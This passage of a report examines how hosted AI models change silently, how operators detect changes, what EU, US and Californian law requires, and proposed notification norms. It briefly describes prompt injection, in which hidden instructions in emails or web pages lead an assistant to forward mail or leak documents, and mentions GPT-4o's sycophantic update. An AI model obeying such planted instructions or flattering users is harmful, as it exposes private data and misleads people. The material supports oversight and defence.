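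The API-TAIL team's method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, catching 10% substitution only 33% of the time in one short-answer test and almost never in one of the long-answer tests. In 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt. The equality and rank-based tests caught none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer comparison, but the team had adapted both to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and other versions might do better.

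API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, though not log probabilities from the service. Outsiders therefore can't use it to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic is serving the model it advertises.

### What a detected change tells the operator

The methods differ in which of the email company's questions they can answer.

| Method | Has anything changed? | Is this the advertised model? | Has a particular ability or safety property changed? |
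|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Only if the results move | No | Yes, if the test covers it |
| Log-probability tracking | Yes, even slightly | Only with a reference | No |
| Tied prompts | Yes, even slightly | No | No |
| Model equality test | Yes, against an earlier sample | Yes, against a trusted copy | No |
| Rank-based test | Only by repeating the audit | Yes | No |
| API-TAIL | Only by repeating the audit | Yes, including partial substitution | No |

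The most sensitive detection methods reveal the least about what a change means. If the log probabilities for the prompt "x" change, the vendor may have replaced the model, installed new chips or changed the system prompt. None of these necessarily makes the assistant worse at resisting hidden instructions. Conversely, a new safety filter might block certain requests without affecting the reply to "x".

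Outsiders have to measure a particular property again to find out whether it has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this for bias by having language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026, making 248,400 API calls in all. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available a year later under the same name and through the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

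The bias persisted, with elite founders receiving more money in all 16 runs, including those with replacement models. A year later, the first audit was still correct about the direction of the bias, but its figures no longer described any of the four models. Facchini could have used a change detector to decide when to repeat the audit, but not to find the new figures.

Asking the model to explain its behaviour doesn't solve this. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model with the same name. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt. The caller couldn't tell whether the rule came from a hidden layer of the service or the model had invented it.

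*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues, from a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay safe after its developer updates it. Operators therefore have to repeat safety tests after each update, so they need to know when one has happened.

### Whether an evaluation still refers to the system in use

An operator can rely on a vendor's published safety evaluation only if it describes the system the operator is using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider fully documented the link between the model it had evaluated and the system it served. The documentation didn't consistently name the exact version tested, show the version in use through the API, or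 explain which changes would lead to a new evaluation or limit the claims based on the old one.

The paper also reports four small probes of live systems. In one, some safety responses redirected the user instead of refusing, which a test that only counts refusals could miss. Another showed differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3. In a third, behaviour varied with the language of the request within one deployment. The last repeated prompts over 30 days with randomness turned off, and the responses changed. The probes show that such variation exists but don't measure how common it is. The researchers also didn't know which version had answered, so they couldn't attribute the differences to the model, a filter or anything else.

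*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model developers and found that seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't connect the names. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

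One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence. Six of the nine developers in the study have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere scored well for transparency, but its terms forbid using the service for benchmarking. Most of the others only prohibit building competing products, which may not cover an operator testing its own assistant.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the underlying problem referential security. It concerns whether people can tell which system an evaluation refers to, and whether that is the system they are using. Someone who says "model X refuses dangerous requests" is claiming both that somebody tested a system and it refused, and that the name X still refers to that system. The statement is "bound" if the name refers to the same configuration for everyone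 who relies on the statement, for as long as they rely on it. Otherwise it is "unbound", and may be true of a system that nobody can find any more.

With ordinary software, anyone can check whether two copies of a program are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes calculated from the files' contents. A security report can include the hash of the program it covers so that readers can check their own copy against it. Without an equivalent for hosted models, a researcher who fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether the original was wrong, the method was different or the model had changed.

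OpenAI used to offer something similar, a "system fingerprint" in each response that identified the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always using the same prompt and settings. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and none accounted for more than 19% of a model's responses. Even dated snapshots had dozens of fingerprints. OpenAI has deprecated the feature, and its newer API leaves it out.

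Many of the 223 fingerprints probably reflect differences between servers that have little effect on the answers. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what makes a fingerprint change. Log-probability tracking found no changes at OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, including one of the snapshots in the fingerprint study, although the two studies covered different periods. Fingerprints change too often for a new one to be a useful warning that the model has changed.

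A stronger solution is attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. The vendor would have to take part, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale doesn't exist yet. Outsiders can run behavioural tests without the vendor's permission, but a vendor that recognised the test prompts could keep its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some of the prompts secret and changing them regularly.

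### What a small operator can afford

Almost any company could afford the API charges for these tests. Suppose the email company has 680 test emails of 1,000 tokens each and gets replies of 200 tokens. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed, $3 per million tokens in and $12 per million out, a full run costs $3.67, or $191 a year if the company runs it weekly. With 3,800 emails, the yearly cost is about $1,070. Marking the answers by hand costs more, since a person who spends a minute on each would need more than 11 hours to mark 680. Most of the test should therefore have answers that a program can check, such as whether the assistant tried to send the email.

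A sensible schedule is to run a cheap detector every hour and the full test set once a week, as well as whenever the detector flags a possible change. The detector costs a few dollars a year at most, but someone has to set it up, and it works only if the API returns log probabilities or allows a low temperature. If the API does neither, the company has to rely on the weekly test. A company that uses a hosted open-weight model can also pay to compare it occasionally with a trusted copy.

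The test set should include the failures that would do the most damage, even if they are rare. If the company tries 300 emails with hidden instructions and the assistant obeys none of them, it can be 95% confident only that the assistant would obey fewer than 1% of such emails. That is a weak guarantee for an assistant that can forward private correspondence, so passing the test does not justify removing limits on what the assistant may send.

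Small tests also miss faults that affect only a few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a check that sent 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of hitting it at least once. User complaints cover far more requests than a small company can test, so the company should record each complaint with the time, the model name and the full exchange.

The company should record the same details for its own tests. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends stating which endpoint a safety check covered and on what date, and repeating the check on a schedule because its result can go out of date. It also recommends testing the whole path from input to answer, including the software library that sends the requests. The researchers found that they had not pinned the library version in one of their own test set-ups.

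## What the law requires when an AI product changes

Vendors usually have no legal duty to announce a change to an AI product. Most of the relevant laws cover a particular kind of product, such as installed software, medical devices or very large models, and apply only to changes that cross some threshold. Even then, the vendor may have to inform an assessor or a regulator rather than the customer.

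### Security patches without new features

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the law that deals most directly with automatic updates. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and most of it applies from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to report new features.

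From December 2027, manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product. They must also tell users when updates are available, let them postpone installation and give them an easy way to turn automatic updates off. Automatic updates needn't be the default in products whose users wouldn't expect them, such as those for professional networks, where a badly timed update could interrupt work.

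Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible", so that users can get a patch without accepting a new feature. With Chrome 148, users had to accept a new feature to get the 127 security fixes.

Another part of the Act weakens this protection. A manufacturer that releases a substantially modified version can stop patching older ones if users can move to the new version free of charge and without paying to adapt their systems. Chrome is free, so if Google added an AI feature in a version that counted as substantially modified, it could apparently limit later patches to that version. Anyone who had declined the feature would then have to accept it or go without the patches. The separation rule may therefore let people delay a feature more than refuse it.

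The Act also leaves out much of the AI that people use at work. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance that excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app that someone installs on a phone but generally not a web application that people open only in a browser. If an installed app needs the manufacturer's own servers to perform one of its functions, the Act covers those servers too. It doesn't cover cloud services that somebody else develops outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so when a small company's app relies on a model rented from OpenAI, a change to that model probably falls outside the Act.

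### When an update creates a new product

Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The modified product counts as a new one, and the manufacturer must check its compliance again, though only for the parts the change affects.

In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission gave examples that are close to the changes AI vendors make.

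| Update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard that only displayed data from machines can now control them | Yes | Its purpose has changed |
| An app for organising emails and messages starts profiling the user and deciding what to show | Yes | Its purpose has changed |
| A monitoring system switches on automated controls that were built in but disabled | No | The manufacturer had already assessed the risks and planned safeguards |
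| An app adds a "remember me" option for logging in | Yes | The stored login creates risks that the manufacturer had not assessed |

An email assistant that moves from drafting emails to sending them resembles the dashboard. If its vendor had considered sending in the original risk assessment and shipped the sending tool behind a feature flag, the assistant would instead resemble the monitoring system. Turning on the flag would then not be a substantial modification, although customers would experience the same change.

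Manufacturers therefore have a reason to assess features long before they release them. This is good for security because someone has to consider the risks in advance, but it doesn't inform customers, since manufacturers don't have to publish their assessments.

The draft also lists questions for manufacturers, including whether an update opens new interfaces or weakens existing safeguards. Claude Code is installed software, and its auto mode would be a hard case because the new default removed a safeguard for people who read every prompt but added one for people who read none. After December 2027, how the law treats such a change would depend largely on what the manufacturer had assessed beforehand.

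The final guidance keeps the general approach. It isn't binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under one amended paragraph even a security update can be a substantial modification if, for instance, it materially alters data flows in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

If an outside body assesses the product, the manufacturer should notify that body of a change that might be substantial. Users must get instructions that cover the product's essential functions and how changes can affect the security of their data. The Act doesn't require a message telling them that a new feature is on.

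### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do and include its release date, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and some information about its training data. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Most open-weight models under free licences are exempt.

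Article 53 requires developers to keep their documentation up to date but sets no notice period, so a developer could comply by revising a page that few customers revisit. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days, but the customer has to know what to ask about. Many changes that affect operators, such as a new system prompt or a stricter filter, might not require an update at all, because the model's documentation could still be accurate.

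The Act has its own concept of substantial modification, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the EU's official journal on July 24, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside other products.

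The threshold for substantial modification is still unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June. CERRE also warns that frequent changes can move a system from one risk category to another.

An organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general office assistant could take on these duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor can't escape responsibility just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples promote them. So if the vendor adds a "rank these applicants" button in an update, the vendor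 is probably responsible.

### Hanff's case against Chrome's model download

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, does give people notice and a chance to refuse. It requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information already there. The main exception is for storage that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2019 Planet49 judgment that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, and that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent.

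Alexander Hanff argues on That Privacy Guy that Chrome's download of a 4 GB model to his computer was unlawful because he had not consented, Chrome works without the file, and he had not requested any service that strictly requires it. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, told the press that users could opt out. Hanff replied in a later post that the law requires opt-in, and Planet49 supports him on that point.

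Google's best reply relies on the exception for storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. A person who installs a browser has asked for a program that browses the web safely, and the model supports scam detection. Software has to store files to work, and browsers don't ask for consent to each one. Chrome saved a list of revoked security certificates within minutes of saving the model. If that list is strictly necessary, Google can argue that a scam detector is too.

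But Chrome protected people from dangerous websites for years without a local language model, and the browser still runs on computers that fail the eligibility check. The model also has functions unrelated to security, such as helping with writing and answering requests from websites. Google would need to show that the exception covers the download even for someone who wants none of those features.

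Taken literally, Hanff's reading also casts doubt on silent security patches, which store files without consent too. EU governments seem to have seen this problem. Their 2021 text for a law to replace the directive included an express exception for security updates, provided that users were told and could postpone them. The Commission gave up on that law in 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act will soon require automatic security updates by default for many products, so it would be odd if the directive forbade them. If patches are lawful, the remaining question is whether a general-purpose language model becomes a security component because one of its uses is detecting scams. That seems doubtful, and Hanff has the stronger argument here, though his post cites no court ruling or regulator's decision about a comparable download.

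Hanff's claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are weaker. Article 25 requires "data protection by default", meaning that default settings should process only the personal data needed for each purpose. An unused file of model weights on a disk processes no one's data. Hanff replies that Chrome profiles the computer's hardware before the download and that the model will handle personal data once it runs. The hardware check may well involve personal data, if Google can link the result to a person. But running a model locally can also reduce the data sent to Google's servers, which is the kind of design Article 25 is supposed to encourage.

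### Who answers for a workplace default

Article 25 places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When staff use an AI assistant at work, the controller is usually their employer, even though the vendor chose the default. In its guidance, the European Data Protection Board tells organisations that use off-the-shelf software to switch off functions that have no legal basis. If Copilot turns on in SharePoint because an administrator missed a notice, the employer may have to justify the result.

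The GDPR requires advance notice to employers of one kind of change. A vendor that handles data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer before it brings in another company to process the data, and must give the customer a chance to object. An email assistant's vendor would normally have to give this notice if it switched to a different developer's model, but not if it moved to a more capable model from the same developer.

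In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the cookie rules, partly because people click through so many banners. Under the proposal, people could refuse with a single click, companies couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least six months, and browsers could send the user's choice automatically. The proposal would also allow storage without consent to keep a requested service or the user's device secure. This would help Google's argument about scam detection, but the new rules would cover only cases involving personal data, so a file that contained none would stay under Article 5(3). The AI omnibus is already law, but this separate proposal still had to go through the legislative process as of July 1 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

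### California's rule for modified frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

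The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a report. This makes the thresholds public but lets each developer set its own.

A developer releasing an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 might sincerely decide that no report was due, since OpenAI had expected that update's effects to be subtle. If the developer did publish a report, the report could still omit flattery, which is far from a catastrophic risk. Changes to routing, reasoning effort or the default model in an app don't modify a model, so they appear to fall outside the rule. The developer also doesn't have to notify anyone directly, so an operator that doesn't check the developer's website could miss a report that fully complies with the law.

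### Approving changes in advance

The US has a more developed system for medical devices. A company must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hardware better than AI software that improves with each round of training. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

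Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan describes the specific changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker sets the pass marks before it knows how the new version performs.

Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it for new models of X-ray scanner, but not to use it on children or look for other conditions. Before each release, the maker must test the program on 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 600 that don't. The plan sets these requirements:

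- The program's detection rate must have a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 90%.
- The share of healthy X-rays it correctly clears must have an interval entirely above 85%.
- It must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in images from each scanner model.

The retrained program finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400), about 1.2 percentage points, so the interval starts at 91.7%. It clears 534 of the 600 healthy X-rays, or 89%, with an interval starting at 86.5%. Both results pass, but the program finds only 51 of the 60 collapsed lungs X-rayed on the new scanner, or 85%, so the maker can't release it.

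After more training, the program finds 57 of 60 on a fresh set of images from the new scanner and passes the other tests again. The maker can now release it without returning to the FDA, though the plan requires the maker to update the labelling and tell hospitals what has changed. (With 60 images, the true detection rate could still be below 90%, so a more cautious plan would require a larger sample.) If the maker later wants the program to find broken ribs as well, it needs a new authorisation.

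The two EU Acts also allow for changes that the manufacturer foresaw. But the FDA reviews the plan and its pass marks beforehand, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act most manufacturers assess their own products. A plan with pass marks is harder to write for a general assistant, because tasks like drafting a tactful email don't have a right answer the way finding a collapsed lung does. But a yes-or-no property, such as whether an assistant can send email without approval, would be easy to include.

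### AI added to products people already had

Consumer and competition authorities have applied older laws to some default changes. In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to home subscriptions. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers saw it only if they began to cancel. *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the annual price of a Personal plan rose from $109 to $159, and a Family plan's from $139 to $179.

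The case concerns what Microsoft told its customers. Had Microsoft mentioned the Classic plan in its emails, it could probably have made Copilot the default for everyone without breaking this law, and many people would still have stayed on the more expensive plan out of inertia. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic. The Federal Court doesn't appear to have published a judgment yet, so the ACCC's claims remain allegations.

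In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into a default. 9Colonne's *Meta faces Italian investigation over AI tool on WhatsApp* quotes the authority's complaint that, from March 2025, Meta had put its AI assistant in a prominent position in WhatsApp and inside the search bar, without users asking for it. The authority suspects abuse of a dominant position, so the harm at issue is to rival assistants.

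In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that would shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp completely by January 15, 2026. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) extended its investigation in November to these terms, which were easier to challenge than the conduct it was already investigating, and imposed interim measures in December. The European Commission (2026) opened its own case that month and later ordered interim measures, finding that Meta's conduct infringed competition law "at first sight". Interim measures preserve competition while a case continues, so they don't settle whether Meta broke the law. The Commission's measures concern rivals' access to WhatsApp and don't require Meta to remove its own assistant or ask users whether they want it.

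The EU's 2019 directive on digital content, which has applied since 2022, comes closest to a general duty to announce changes. When a consumer has a continuing contract for a digital service, the supplier can make changes beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra, and the supplier tells them about it clearly. If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the supplier must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for their personal data, so it could reach free AI apps, but it doesn't cover business customers.

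### How little of this reaches the operator

Suppose the email assistant described at the start of this report gains the ability to send emails, and the vendor turns that ability on by default for an EU company with 5,000 employees. Few of these rules would require anyone to tell the company.

| Rule | Status | Who must be informed | Does it reach the new sending feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 2027 | An outside assessor, if there is one; users, through the instructions | Possibly, if staff use an installed app and the vendor had not assessed sending |
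| AI Act, model documentation | Since August 2025 | Companies that build on the model | No, because the model is the same |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | An outside assessor in some cases; operators, through the instructions | No, for ordinary email |
| ePrivacy Directive | In force | The user, before anything is stored or read | Only if the feature stores or reads something on the device |
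| GDPR, new subcontractors | In force | The customer, beforehand | Only if another company will process the data |
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The public, by the time of release | No, because the model is the same |
| Digital content directive | Since 2022 | The consumer, sometimes in advance | No, because the customer is a business |

Under the directive, a person using the same assistant at home would be entitled to a clear explanation of the change, while a company with 5,000 mailboxes would have only what its contract provides. Lawmakers presumably assumed that businesses can negotiate for themselves. A bank with 50,000 seats may well get a notice clause, but a firm of 20 people will generally have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

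If the company had to assess the assistant's privacy risks before using it, the GDPR requires the company to review that assessment when the risks change, such as when an assistant that drafts messages becomes able to send them. This duty applies even if the vendor had no legal duty to tell the company about the change.

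## Deployment norms that would make new capabilities visible

The law rarely requires vendors to tell operators about new capabilities, so operators depend mostly on what vendors volunteer or agree to in contracts. Researchers have proposed norms to fill this gap, and software companies already follow some of them in other products. Applying every norm to every change would give administrators too many notices to read, so vendors first need a way to tell which changes deserve attention.

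### Sorting changes by what they add

Microsoft lets administrators filter its notices by seven tags, including "Major update", "Data privacy" and "User impact", but none marks changes that let an assistant take new actions or act with less approval. Importance is also a poor criterion for deciding which changes need a notice, because vendors misjudge it. OpenAI, for example, thought the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was too subtle to announce.

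It is more reliable to sort changes by what they add. Let D be the data a system can read, A the actions it can take, and F the actions it can take without approval. An update is a capability expansion if:

**D, A or F contains something after the update that it did not contain before**

A vendor can check this against the software's permissions without judging how much anyone will care. When the hypothetical email assistant gains the ability to send, A grows. If the vendor later drops the approval step, F grows but A stays the same. A new tone, a stricter filter or a new model changes behaviour but leaves all three sets the same.

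| What the change adds | Example | Proportionate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access to new data | The assistant can search shared files as well as the mailbox | Direct notice; off until an administrator accepts |
| Power to take new actions | It can send emails | Direct notice; off until an administrator accepts |
| Freedom from approval | It can send them without asking | The same, plus a message to the users who used to approve |
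| Different behaviour with the same powers | It writes shorter replies | A log entry, and direct notice if the measured change is large |

The test works only if the vendor describes powers narrowly. An assistant that already has permission to "use a web browser" can gain the ability to book flights without adding anything to A.

Behaviour is harder to sort because someone has to measure it. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses "update opacity", where even expert users can't tell why a new version gives a different answer to the same question. It considers one remedy, software that explains why the answer changed, though such explanations would only approximate how the model actually reached its answers.

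Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a threshold instead. The vendor chooses several measurements of the system, records them at launch and repeats them after each update. In the simplest version, it notifies users if:

**sum of |measurement at launch − measurement now| > ε**

Suppose the email assistant marks 20% of emails as urgent at launch, and three updates raise this to 23%, 26% and 29%. Each update adds only three percentage points, but the third brings the total change since launch to nine, which exceeds an ε of eight and triggers a notice. Measuring from launch therefore catches gradual change. If the figure stayed that high, later updates would also trigger notices, so the vendor would need to reset the baseline after telling customers.

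Averages can hide important changes in how a system treats particular groups. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical hospital system that advises doctors whether to transfer stroke patients. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. A threshold on overall accuracy would not detect this change, so the vendor has to measure important groups separately.

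### When a better model makes an old permission riskier

A new model can make an assistant more dangerous without changing D, A or F. Suppose an assistant is allowed to run commands on a company's servers without approval, and an email contains hidden instructions for a harmful job that takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 97% per step, that rises to about 74%. The administrator who granted the permission may have relied, knowingly or not, on the old model's failures.

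A vendor should treat a substantially better model as a capability expansion if the system can take consequential actions without approval. Until the operator has repeated its tests, it could let the new model read and draft but require approval for those actions. For a chatbot with no tools, a log entry would usually be enough.

Two capabilities can be harmless separately but risky together. An assistant that reads web pages can encounter hidden instructions, and if it can also send email, those instructions could cause it to leak a document. If the vendor adds these capabilities six months apart, an administrator may approve each without thinking about the other. Each update notice should therefore list everything the assistant will be able to do, as well as what is new.

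A rule that covers only expansions would not apply when a company removes a capability, as OpenAI did when it stopped automatically sending free users' questions to a reasoning model. People who rely on a capability need notice of its removal, although they don't need to approve new risks.

### Identifying the version that answered

A served-version identifier is a label on each answer that shows which configuration produced it. It should cover the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the model. An operator that receives a complaint could then check whether the system had changed since its last test.

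Investigators also need to know which version of a model was deployed. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in several jurisdictions took action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

The hosting company Replicate comes closest to this norm. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later check that a version hasn't changed. By contrast, none of the seven developers in their study that also run a chatbot reveals which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

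Printing a label takes little effort, though the vendor has to record what each one means. The main difficulty is deciding when to change the label. OpenAI's system fingerprints changed so often that a new one meant little, but they could still show which snapshot an alias pointed to. Ristea and Mavroudis found that the alias "gpt-4o" shared 94% of the fingerprints of the August 2024 snapshot. Separate labels for the model, instructions, filters, tools and servers would let operators ignore routine server changes. A dishonest vendor could still attach a false label, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

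### Keeping a tested version available

*LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists relying on a model alias alone among the bad habits in software that uses language models. It recommends specifying a fixed model version and updating it through a formal change process. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had already checked whether developers published a versioning protocol under which a fixed version number always meant the same model. It allowed the model behind a version name to change if the name made this clear, as "latest" does.

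Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers. Five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

A snapshot also needs a minimum support period. Anthropic kept the Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot of August 5, 2025 for a year, so a company that adopted it ten months after release would have had only two months of use. A guaranteed minimum overlap between a model and its recommended replacement would be more useful to operators, because they can test the replacement only during that time.

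For example, Claude Opus 4.5 retires in January 2027, and its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, will retire no earlier than September 22, 2027. If that date is a year after Opus 5.5's release, as is usual, the two models overlap for four months. An operator that starts testing when Opus 5.5 comes out would then have twice as long to test as one that waits for the 60-day retirement notice.

Different hosts may keep a model for different lengths of time. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku listed for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. This can help an operator that needs more time, but it means the same model name has two retirement dates.

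### Direct notice with time to refuse

Direct notice has to arrive before the change, reach someone who can act on it, and explain how to refuse. GitHub's 28-day window and the 30-day delay Microsoft offers for some Copilot features nearly meet this standard. Ordinary users sometimes get notice too. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced three months ahead that it would retire its GPT-5 models from ChatGPT.

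Microsoft introduced its new release options less carefully. According to Office Watch, the rollout began the day they were announced, and people with home subscriptions got no control over when they receive features.

Sending a notice doesn't prove that the right person knows about the change. In Ferrario and Hatherley's hospital example, four days after the update, a doctor keeps an elderly patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The vendor can show that its system still met the required standard, and the hospital can show that it had trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want vendors to record that customers have acknowledged each notice. Doctors would see a short banner in the software they already use, while auditors would get the full record.

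A notice period is hard to set because organisations review changes at very different speeds. A week may be enough for a small firm, while a bank may need three months. If the feature turns on at the deadline, any single period will be too short for some organisations. The vendor can avoid guessing how long reviews take by leaving the feature off until someone at the organisation accepts it.

### New powers off until somebody accepts them

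Software platforms have handled new permissions this way for years. When an app that works with code on GitHub requests more permissions, GitHub notifies the account owner. Unless the owner approves the request, the app keeps only the permissions it already had and may not work as expected.

Chrome is stricter with extensions, the small programs that people add to the browser. If an update requires permissions that trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user approves them. Devlin Cronin, replying to Vipul's *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* (2017), explained that the rule protects users' security and privacy by preventing extensions from gaining new powers without the user's knowledge.

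Developers can lose users by asking for new permissions. Maddock reports in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* that those users left within a few days, compared with the usual 700 or so a day. He thinks most of them had stopped using the extension and only remembered it when Chrome asked them to approve the change. He needed to let a website open two pop-up windows, but the permission also covered the camera, microphone and location. He had given Google a reason for the request, as its rules require, but Chrome didn't show that reason to users. He eventually made the permission optional and asked for it only when someone needed the feature.

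GitHub's design is the better model for AI products because refusing a new permission doesn't remove the old ones. An administrator who has to choose between letting an assistant send emails and losing the assistant altogether will be under pressure to accept. Maddock's experience also shows why requests should be narrow and give a reason. IronVest's help page *Why did Chrome disable the extension?*, for example, lists each new permission and the security feature that needs it.

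This norm keeps useful features from people whose administrators never look at the setting, which is a good reason to apply it only to features that access new data, take new actions or require less approval. Administrators may also get tired of accepting features one by one and approve everything in advance, as many Claude Code users did with shell commands.

### Choices that survive an update

A vendor can't respect an earlier refusal unless it has recorded it. Each setting therefore needs at least three states: on, off and never chosen. These are trivial to store, yet Microsoft treated a deliberate "off" in a Power BI setting as if the user had never chosen.

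The vendor also has to decide what a choice covers. At GitHub, a choice covers only the named model, not its successor. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* describes a more durable approach, in which the choice applies to a permission across versions. If a user has already granted an optional permission and an update makes it required, Chrome doesn't disable the extension for that user.

An AI vendor could apply the same idea to an administrator's refusals. An administrator who forbids an assistant to send email should not have to forbid it again when the vendor replaces the model, renames the product or moves the setting to another control panel. The vendor can occasionally remind the administrator of the refusal, since people change their minds and a refusal from two years ago may have concerned a fault that no longer exists. If the administrator doesn't reply, the refusal should stay in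 place.

### Security fixes without the new feature

People should be able to install a security fix without accepting a new capability. Maintaining a separate version for each combination of features would take a lot of work, because ten optional features can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. It takes less work to ship the same code to everyone and leave new features switched off.

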